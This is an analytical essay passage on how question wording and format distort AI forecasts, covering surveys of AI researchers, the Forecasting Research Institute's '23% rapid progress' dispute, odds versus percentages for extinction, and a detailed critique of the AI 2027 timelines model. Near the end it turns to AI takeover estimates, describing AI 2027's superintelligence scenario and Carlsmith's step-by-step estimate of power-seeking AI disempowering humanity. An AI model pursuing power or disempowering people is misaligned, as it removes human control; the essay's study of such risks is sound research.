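Forecasters can also avoid precision by using words such as "likely", but different readers take these words to mean different probabilities. Some organisations try to fix this by publishing a scale that assigns each phrase a numerical range. Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested how well 1,202 people's interpretations matched such a scale when they saw the phrase, the number or both. People who saw a number, with or without the phrase, agreed with the scale more closely and distinguished better between low and high probabilities than people who saw only the phrase. They were also less prone to the "fifty-fifty blip", in which people use 50% to mean that they have no idea. This matters for AI surveys because researchers who have never thought about a question can easily answer 50%.

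Forecasters who turn out to be wrong may also keep more credibility if they used a number. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, reproduced an earlier finding of this effect when forecasters gave a low probability to something that then happened. The advantage reversed when the unlikely event didn't happen, and it disappeared for high probabilities. They argue that words imply a recommendation. "It's unlikely" sounds like advice not to worry, which looks bad if the event happens and good if it doesn't, while "20%" is closer to a bare estimate.

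If AGI arrives in 2029, people will probably judge a forecaster who called that "unlikely" more harshly than one who gave it a 20% chance, even if both meant the same thing.

### Probabilities mistaken for shares

Numbers have their own problem, which is that a percentage can be a percentage of many things. Election forecasts are the best-studied case. A forecaster can report the share of the vote that a candidate should expect or the candidate's chance of winning, and these can be very different numbers. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, then:

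chance of winning = Φ((s − 50) / σ)

Here s is the expected share of a two-party vote, σ is the standard error of the forecast, and Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, uses the example of a candidate on 52% with a standard error of two points. Journalists used to call this a statistical dead heat, but it implies an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. The same formula gives these values:

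| Expected vote share | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 51% | 69% |
| 52% | 84% |
| 53% | 93% |
| 54% | 98% |

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people respond to election forecasts given as a vote share or as a chance of winning. According to Pew Research Center, 4,151 participants read about a made-up Senate race in which Candidate A shared most of their views and was better qualified. They then saw a projection based on the same numbers, shown for example as a vote share of 55%, plus or minus two, or as the equivalent chance of winning. The study found that the chance of winning made people more certain about the outcome and confused many of them. It also found that probabilistic forecasts could reduce turnout, presumably because people have less reason to vote when a race seems settled.

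Part of the extra certainty may be justified. A candidate with an 84% chance of winning is the clear favourite, and someone who reads a 52% vote share as a coin toss has underestimated her. Reading 84% as a share of the vote, however, is clearly a mistake, since that would be a historic landslide. Gelman agrees with Westwood and colleagues that probabilistic forecasts are a disaster in practice. He also points out that if people will misunderstand a 70% chance anyway, forecasters have an incentive to publish 98% and get more attention.

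AI surveys can cause the same confusion because they report both how probable experts think an event is and how many experts think so. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A hurried reader could misread this as "half of researchers expect extinction" or "a 50% chance of extinction". If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance, the share giving at least 10% would be 100%, even though none of them would expect extinction.

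An election has one outcome that everybody recognises, and people have seen many elections. Readers of AI forecasts have less to check a percentage against, so the confusion may well be worse for them, though nobody seems to have measured it.

### Every task and every occupation

The 69-year gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour comes from this survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The dates should therefore be close together, but they have been far apart in all three surveys that asked both questions:

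| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Unless people ignored it, slow adoption can't explain the gap, even though "full automation" sounds as though businesses would have to install the machines, which would take time. Differences between respondents are also an unlikely explanation, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random.

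The questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just imagined a robot surgeon may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Asking about "every task" straight after the same list of jobs would help to find out.

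There is no good way to choose between 2047 and 2116. Asking about jobs may have improved the forecasts by making respondents think about concrete obstacles, or worsened them by drawing attention to a few unusually hard cases. Both dates come from the largest survey of AI researchers to date, but a reader who sees only one will not know about the other. That reader might expect such machines to arrive before they retire if told 2047, but not until their grandchildren's lifetime if told 2116.

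### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The date of 2047 also obscures a second difference in wording. Half of the researchers gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone within certain numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put an even chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. If people had a settled view of how the probability rises over time, both wordings would produce the same curve.

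The two groups, each asked with a different wording, gave dates of roughly 2057 and 2040. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged all the curves, which produced 2047. If they had used only one of the wordings, they would have published a date about ten years later or seven years earlier, even with the same population surveyed in the same month.

The gap between the wordings is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap is no reason to dismiss the move, because both surveys used both wordings, and even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37. A survey can therefore show fairly well whether opinion is changing even if it is a poor guide to the date. But if two surveys use different wordings, the wording alone could look like a change of mind.

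Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found an effect of similar size in a separate survey of 296 machine learning researchers, most of whom answered in late 2019. Researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities for fixed years. If the second group's typical answer were 50 years, the first group's would be about 21. In a statistical model that included the researchers' backgrounds and the features of the survey, only this difference in wording clearly predicted timeline length.

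Zhang and colleagues' survey also provides weak evidence that researchers may pay too little attention to the definition. They asked most participants about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is an easier standard than beating human workers at every task, so it should produce an earlier date. But the combined date was 2060, compared with 2058 for the harder standard in the 2016 survey (analysed in the same way). The easier standard seems to have hardly moved the date, even though a change in wording that shouldn't matter moved it by decades. The evidence is weak because opinion could have shifted in the three years between the surveys.

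One likely cause of the wording effect is that people can't always answer honestly when a question fixes the probability and asks for a year. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach the milestone. Asked for the probability within 50 years, she can answer 45%. Asked for the year by which the probability reaches 90%, she has to make up a date, because she never puts the probability above 70%. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, warn that the lack of a "never" option may have made answers in this format too early in their own survey. The curves that Grace and Zhang fitted add to the problem because they always reach 100% eventually. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey handled this better by separately reporting the chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

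The years listed in a question may also act as hints. Respondents who see 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that the researchers consider these the relevant years, and spread their probabilities accordingly. A similar effect appears in household surveys about inflation, where the average answer depends on the midpoint of the scale and the width of its intervals. Researchers could test this by offering some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead.

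The effect doesn't appear in every survey. Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, using both formats, and found no significant difference between the formats (p = 0.882). This is weaker counterevidence than it looks, because the fixed dates were 2024, 2034 and 2100, and the result depends heavily on how the team fitted curves across the 66 years between the last two. The researchers' median answers were 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2071. The researchers who gave years instead had a median of 2050.

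Forecasts also seem steadier when the question is more concrete. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, a pilot project that collected predictions about three studies in development economics, researchers randomly varied the units, the reference values and the way people entered their answers. These changes mostly didn't affect the predictions, though the width of the slider had some effect. It isn't surprising that answers about AGI depend more on the wording and figures in the question, since forecasters have no past cases to draw on, as economists do when they predict the result of a trial.

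In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the rouble's exchange rate in a series of surveys. Participants used two formats, giving values for fixed probabilities and probabilities for fixed values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that fixed probabilities are better for finding skilled forecasters, although some participants found that format confusing and entered numbers in an impossible order.

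That result doesn't mean that the earlier AI dates are right. Zhu and colleagues measured how consistently each format separates good forecasters from bad ones, which a format could do even if everyone's dates were too early. They also had to score the two formats with different formulas. Their simulations suggest that the formula for fixed values brings scores closer together when events turn out as expected, which would make skill harder to detect in that format even if people forecast equally well in both.

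### The dispute over a 23% chance of "rapid" progress

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Forecasting Research Institute, November 2025) describes a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 people with strong forecasting records and 1,400 members of the public. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes every freelance software engineer and does years of research in months or less.

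The institute had shown the experts a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The 23% was therefore the experts' average prediction of the share of the panel that would choose the rapid scenario, not the probability they gave to rapid progress. The institute had reported this share as a probability, which is like saying that a candidate with 55% of the vote had a 55% chance of winning.

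Critics soon pointed this out in an online forum, and one of them worked through how far apart the two numbers could be. Let r be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share that she expects to choose it anyway if it isn't. Her best prediction of the share is:

predicted share = r·a + (1 − r)·b

With r at 23%, a at 90% and b at 20%, the predicted share is 36%. The formula also works backwards, and shows that quite different beliefs could lie behind an answer of 23%:

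| Expected share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Expected share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expert's own probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The two numbers are equal only if the expert thinks that the panel will judge perfectly, or if the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Few people would do this algebra during a long survey. Many probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one member of the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question. If most people misread it in that way, the original sentence may have been closer to what the experts believed than the question's wording suggests, but nobody can tell from the answers whether they did.

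The critics also objected that the question had no separate option for experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario, a problem that a correction to the wording could not fix. Experts had to divide 100% between three scenarios, and even the slow one included AI that could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. The label "slow" may have made such abilities seem like a minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some people had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author also stressed that panel members only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" covered anything slower too. That is a fair reading of the question, but it means that a vote for "slow" doesn't show that someone expects such robots.

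The institute's authors also defended the question's odd form. They wanted to score the experts' accuracy in 2030. People will probably still disagree then about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. One of them gave the example of a stubborn panel member who will vote "rapid" whatever happens but can still make a useful prediction about his peers. They agreed that the report should describe the answers correctly, and changed it to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". But they disputed that the mistake mattered much to the report, which had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence. The critic who did the algebra agreed that the other findings still stood.

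The reply is reasonable about the report as a whole, but readers tend to repeat individual findings, and a "23% chance of rapid progress" is much easier to repeat than the corrected sentence. The critic suggested asking for both a plain probability and a prediction about the panel, of which only the second can be scored. The institute's later question about AGI is also an improvement, because a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists is a single event with a date. A probability for that event can be read literally, although it is still a probability about the panel's opinion.

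Economists reused the three scenarios in a survey that ran until February 2026 and told participants to allow for uncertainty about AI's abilities and about how experts would disagree. The median economist in that survey gave the rapid scenario 10%, while the median economist on the institute's own panel gave it 20% that February. The difference could come from who took part or from the timing, since most of the first survey took place earlier.

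### Percentages and odds

The problem can be much worse for very small probabilities than for dates that differ by a factor of two. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey in which 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between the medians of skilled forecasters (1%) and experts (6%), so the public's view looked unremarkable.

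In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". It also gave them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. These were the median answers:

| | As a percentage | As odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
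| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A newspaper could have used the first column to report that educated Americans are seriously worried about extinction, or the second to report that they think extinction is less likely than a randomly chosen baby becoming president. Most of these people probably thought extinction was possible but unlikely, without having a particular number in mind, and then chose one that meant "unlikely" in the format they were given. On a percentage scale that is something like 5%, and hardly anyone would type 0.0000067%. Odds tend to make people think of lotteries and lightning strikes, which have much smaller probabilities.

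The ratio of 750,000 shows how unstable the answers are, but not how much of the instability comes from the format, because the follow-up introduced the odds and the examples at the same time. Rare examples may have lowered the answers whatever the format. If the examples had been a roll of a die and a fatal car accident, people might have answered 1 in 50. Giving some people percentages with rare examples, and others odds with common ones, would separate the two effects.

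It is also unclear whether experts would do the same. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among them, because most had already thought carefully about extinction and skilled forecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. This seems likely, but a much smaller effect could still be very large. If answering in odds lowered the experts' median for AI-caused extinction by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000, and some governments might treat the risk quite differently.

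There is some evidence that AI researchers' answers are stable when the format stays the same. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey by Grace and colleagues explains that researchers received one of three versions of a question about extinction or a similar loss of human control. One version covered only the next hundred years. All three had medians of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts takes this as a sign that the researchers' views are robust to variations in the question, and it does make it less likely that a quirk in one version produced the result. But the hundred-year limit should have lowered the answers at least a little, and 5% and 10% are also the numbers people choose when they want a small percentage. Giving a random third of researchers the same question in odds would be a much more demanding test, and it would be very easy to add to the next survey.

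## Simulation models and the dispute over AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It has two endings, and humanity survives only one of them. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with five research appendices, and almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. One appendix described a computer model used to estimate when the first big step in the story might happen. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model that was almost as long as the appendix. The argument that followed was partly about how such a model affects readers, who may mistake a guess for a calculation or may be able to check the guess because the model spells it out.

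### How the model produced a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company has a superhuman coder in March 2027.

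The simpler of their two versions extends METR's time-horizon trend until AI systems can do long enough tasks. These were the main inputs:

| Input | Central value (80% range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, from measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | Lifland: 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years); Jurkovic: 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judgment |
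| Chance that growth is exponential, faster or slower | Lifland: 45%, 45%, 10%; Jurkovic: 50%, 40%, 10% | Judgment |
| Change in doubling time if growth isn't exponential | 10% per doubling (no range) | Judgment |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Judgment, from measured price trends |
| How much a superhuman coder speeds up research on algorithms | Lifland: 8.5 times (2.5 to 40); Jurkovic: 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Judgment |

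In each run, the program draws a random value for every uncertain input. It calculates how many doublings separate 15 minutes from the required time horizon, adds up how long they take, and adds the extra months for speed and cost. It then shortens the total to account for better AI speeding up AI research. After many runs, the probability for 2027 is the share of runs that finish that year.

Lifland's ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times 15 minutes. Growing from 15 minutes to that length takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months at 4.5 months each. Jurkovic's month and a half is 240 hours, which takes 9.9 doublings, or 45 months. These totals leave out the extra months and the speed-up from AI research.

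With Lifland's inputs, the median run reached a superhuman coder in August 2027, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from October 2025 to 2039. The runs contain no information beyond the inputs and the rules for combining them, and adding more runs only makes the curve of results smoother. But a smooth curve built from thousands of runs can look like a large body of data.

The second version, which Lifland preferred, started from the date when AI systems would match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work, which can involve large codebases. For the gap between work with clear feedback and work without it, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges, using the AI system o3-mini for the arithmetic. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, and Lifland wrote, "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that." Readers who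 get that far down the page can see how loose the estimate is, but those who see only "6 [0.8, 45]" in the summary table might mistake it for a measurement.

This version gave a median of December 2028 with Lifland's inputs. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied their own inputs and got 2032.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In the faster-than-exponential runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With the central values, the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time for n doublings is:

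4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling period. Counting from April 2025, the time horizon becomes infinite in January 2029, even before the program allows for AI speeding up research. After t months the time horizon is:

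H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The curve hardly differs from an ordinary exponential in the first year:

| Months after start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 work-years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 work-years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The appendix described this curve in one sentence, without an equation. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal worked out the equation and pointed out that it always reaches infinity. Unlike Eriksson's nonsense equation, this one would have helped readers, because few would notice that "10% less time" means the curve reaches infinity by a fixed date.

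The time until the end date is the first doubling time divided by the percentage reduction, so it is very sensitive to both. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the time horizon would become infinite in October 2032. With a 15% reduction, that date would be October 2027. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% reduction, which titotal considered one of the model's most important inputs. Lifland added some in a revision the following month.

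The runs stop when they reach the required time horizon, so none of them reaches infinity. But the faster curve still makes some large disagreements matter very little. Lifland's required time horizon was about 83 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds 29 months on the exponential curve but only about eight on the faster one, where reaching Lifland's threshold takes 37 months and reaching Jurkovic's takes 29.

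The starting time horizon doesn't affect the end date. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the program still gave 2026 as the most likely year for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) that nobody should change this input alone. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker system should start with a much slower doubling. By that logic, a system with a 15-nanosecond time horizon would need about 16 years for its first doubling.

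This is a fair defence of the curve, but it depends heavily on 4.5 months being the right doubling time for a 15-minute system. That figure was a compromise between trends METR had measured over different periods and tasks. Using the long-run doubling time of seven months instead would make the end date more than two years later.

### What the critique found

titotal's main complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had little reason to choose this curve. One of their arguments was that, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this applies to AI systems, which learn from examples, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short jobs. A footnote argued that companies now release their systems sooner after training. titotal showed that this pointed the other way, because if older systems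 were ready long before their release, progress since then has been slower than it looks. The forecasters withdrew the footnote's argument.

In their reply, the forecasters put more weight on another argument. An AI system that is better than people at every task would succeed no matter how long the task takes a person, so its time horizon would be infinite. Since exponential growth never reaches infinity, growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such a system ever arrives. The argument seems right if one accepts that definition of a time horizon, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or whether 10% is the right reduction. Lifland tried to check the 10% by estimating how much easier doublings get, without first looking at what the estimates implied for the curve. The estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between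 weeks and years. The forecasters kept a constant reduction anyway because they found no equally simple curve that fitted better.

titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. For 2022, it gave a research speed of about 0.6, as if AI were slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% *faster* between 2022 and 2024. The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed from AI to grow exponentially, from 0.1 (a speed of 1.1) to 7.5 (a speed of 8.5). Halfway through a run, the speed should have been:

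1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The program had interpolated between the full speeds instead:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

AI therefore sped up research far too much in the middle of each run. Fixing this moved the median about nine months later. It also made the faster-than-exponential runs fit past time horizons much better. The forecasters attributed the better fit largely to luck, since they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it.

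The write-up also differed from the code. For the second version, the appendix showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which reached the level of the best humans in 2026, but the program never used this curve. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal first wrote that the appendix had left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised. The forecasters said that the curve had informed their ranges, and they added a sentence to make this clear. The original presentation was close to mathiness, because a reader could easily have thought that the fitted curve produced the result.

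A widely shared graph showed the time horizon curving upwards to the level of a superhuman coder in March 2027, but the model hadn't produced that curve. Scott Alexander, who wrote the text of AI 2027, called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo posted new METR results that seemed to follow it. The graph's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The first version of the graph also showed one system at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out two early systems that would have made the fit look worse.

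The forecasters apologised for the graph, and later found that they had also drawn the curve with the wrong formula. They argued that the curve had understated their case, because it rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical path to March 2027, so new results would have looked even more impressive next to the real model. They may be right, but the mistake still mattered to anyone who trusted the model because the curve closely fit the old data.

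titotal's last objection was that many different futures fit the same data. These are six examples, with the dates when AI would reach the time horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required:

| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid 2026 | Mid 2026 |
| AI 2027's faster curve, with research speed-ups | Mid 2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster trend of 2024–25 continues | Mid 2027 | Mid 2029 |
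| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid 2029 | Mid 2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these, and some fit only if one has a reason to ignore certain points. The forecasters liked this part of the critique and agreed with it. They differed over what follows. titotal thought that nobody should base decisions on one narrow slice of the possibilities, while the forecasters thought that the possibilities included 2027 and that people should prepare for it.

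### What the forecasters corrected and kept

The AI Futures Project had offered to pay for finding errors, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing all the issues they raised, along with a few smaller changes, moved the median of Lifland's time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

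The AI Futures Project described this as a substantial change, but a normal one in a young field. It kept its conclusion that 2027 was a plausible year, and even said it should have given more than 45% to faster-than-exponential growth. The conclusion still holds after the corrections, since 30% is a serious possibility, but a model could be wrong in many ways and still make 2027 look plausible. The corrected median was well inside the original 80% range, so readers who had paid attention to the range had less reason to be surprised than those who remembered August 2027.

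### What the mathematics adds to judgment

titotal argued that people shouldn't make decisions using a model that has neither a strong theoretical basis nor a good record against existing data. Lifland replied that they can't avoid making some assumption about AI timelines. Somebody deciding whether to go to law school pays a large cost now for a career that AGI might cut short. If she ignores AGI because it is speculative, she is acting as though it is far away. On this view the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and the forecasters wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone".

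Whether the model helps depends on how people use it. If a law student treats its output as one more uncertain opinion, it is unlikely to hurt her and may draw her attention to something she had missed. If she trusts the output more than she would have trusted the guesses that went into it, she may be worse off than if she had relied on intuition alone. The forecasters also compared AI 2027 to the war games that armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The comparison fits the story better than the model, because a war game can be useful without predicting when the invasion will happen.

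*The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's critique but defends the use of imperfect models. Its author had downloaded the simulation code before the critique appeared and set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero, because the assumption looked suspicious. This illustrates the main argument for formal models, which is that other people can find and change the assumptions in a model but not those behind a forecaster's intuition. However, the author had not realized quite how strange the curve was and had missed several of the other problems.

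The blogger dynomight, in *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, asks how much the mathematics contributes. According to the essay, the classic way to forecast is to think hard and make up some numbers. Using mathematics still requires this, but the numbers go into equations. The essay's alternative, scribbling, is to sketch plausible continuations of the data by hand. This would be quicker, and readers would not mistake the result for a measurement.

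A hand-drawn curve could have contained the same assumption as the AI 2027 curve, but titotal couldn't have calculated an end date from it or run it backwards. However, someone drawing a curve by hand would never have made the research speed-up error, which took nine months off the median. The mathematics made that error possible and also helped critics find it. It was more useful on the question of thresholds, because hardly anyone could tell by intuition that an 83-fold disagreement might change the forecast by only eight months.

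A model can also draw attention away from factors that are hard to include in it, as FutureSearch's forecasters pointed out in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*. Lifland seems to have partly agreed, since he used his judgment to adjust the December 2028 median from his preferred version to 2030 to account for what it left out. In an online discussion, he also accepted that he had probably chosen some inputs partly to fit his existing beliefs, though he had tried not to. If so, the model and his intuition weren't independent evidence, and their agreement should have reassured readers less than it appeared to.

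### How a title became a prediction

In January 2026, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had predicted "the end of the world would happen in April 2027" and that the team was going back on its predictions. When AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. AI 2027 also had an ending in which humanity survives.

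According to the first footnote on the website, the story showed roughly the forecasters' most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year often comes before the median in these forecasts because some simulation runs take decades, which makes the median later. In Lifland's revised time-horizon version, for example, 2027 was the most likely year but the median was February 2029. Kokotajlo has said that he chose 2027 when it was his median. Later modelling moved the median to 2028, but the team didn't want to rewrite the whole story for a one-year change.

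That decision was understandable, but it put the year in the title and the explanation in a footnote. In late November 2025, the team added a clearer note to the website. Two months later, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of substantial errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent and Inc., and listed the models' outputs separately from the team's overall forecasts. Journalists should have read the footnote, but a forecaster who names a scenario after a year can expect people to remember the year and judge the forecast by it.

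### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The articles were reacting to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December. With central inputs, its median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old versions. The forecasters said that most of the delay came from changes in how they modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less from new data about AI. A reader could take this as a sign of honest work, but it also means that the structure of the first model had moved the forecast by several years. The 80% range covered only uncertainty about the inputs, so readers could not see how much the structure mattered until somebody built a different model.

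The new model no longer used RE-Bench and included the past in its simulations, as titotal had recommended. Its announcement warned near the top that only some inputs were based on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses. The original appendix had no such warning until that month. The new model kept the faster-than-exponential curve, with a central reduction of 8% per doubling instead of 10%.

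Forecast dates began moving earlier again in 2026, when Kokotajlo first moved his to mid 2028. In November, METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", they moved their dates for AI able to replace human AI researchers earlier, to 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

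This time new evidence was the main reason for the change. The forecasters checked it against several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. The full model's earlier median, February 2027, came only from the few runs that matched METR's estimate. Relying on those runs requires the strong assumption that the model is right about everything except how likely the present situation was. The simple extrapolations are easier to check and would have supported a similar headline.

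The return to 2027 doesn't show that the original model was sound either, because that model contained the bug and the November forecast was for a harder milestone than a superhuman coder. How accurate the forecasts have been is a separate question from whether the reasoning was sound when readers first saw it.

### Who was misled, and who found the errors

According to titotal, a casual reader might see the data and graphs and assume the results were well-founded extrapolations. The AI Futures Project answered that the story had gone viral but the timeline model hadn't. This is probably true, and the press mistakes about 2027 came from the title and the story. But a model can make a story more credible even to people who never look at the model. Lifland acknowledged that Alexander and others had sometimes cited the length of the supporting research as a reason to take the story seriously.

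The team wrote the story and the timeline model in parallel and used the model largely as a check, but many people seem to have thought that the model generated the story. One person in the online discussion reported that most of the people he had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that it hadn't. In August 2026, the interviewer on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) still had to ask how far the story illustrated the forecasts. These are anecdotes, and nobody has tested whether people find AI 2027 more believable with its appendices than without them. A simple experiment could give some readers the story alone, some the story with a link to the model, and some the story with a plain statement that the dates were largely guesses.

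Lifland knew that without such a statement, some readers might have too much confidence in the model. But he said in the discussion that he was hesitant to add one because people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting might conclude that the model was useless, when he thought it was informative. He added one in December 2025, eight months after publication.

The case that publishing the model exposed its errors is much better documented. titotal found the bug and the unused RE-Bench curve because the team had published about 300 lines of code. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a wrong answer at length is how one gets thoughtful criticism, although he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Review before publication had worked less well. The team said that hundreds of people had given feedback on AI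 2027, but one of the forecasters later estimated that the timeline model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. The same forecaster thought that almost none of the reviewers had looked at the model. Readers therefore had little reason to take the number of reviewers as a sign that the model was sound.

The model therefore helped a few technical readers find its errors, but it may well have made the story look better supported to many more who never saw the corrections. The critics needed the code and the list of inputs, while the RE-Bench curve and the hand-made graph did more to make the forecast look like an extrapolation from data. The team could have left out the curve and the graph with little loss to the critics.

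## Takeover probabilities built from steps or told as stories

AI has never taken control from humans, so forecasters have no past trend to extend, as METR does with time horizons. Some divide a takeover into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply the estimates. Others tell a story about how it could happen, as AI 2027 does, and let readers judge how likely it seems. The same person could easily arrive at a lower probability from a list of steps than from a good story.

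### Six steps to 5%

The best-known estimate built from steps is by Joe Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good the future can be. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

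| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build very capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
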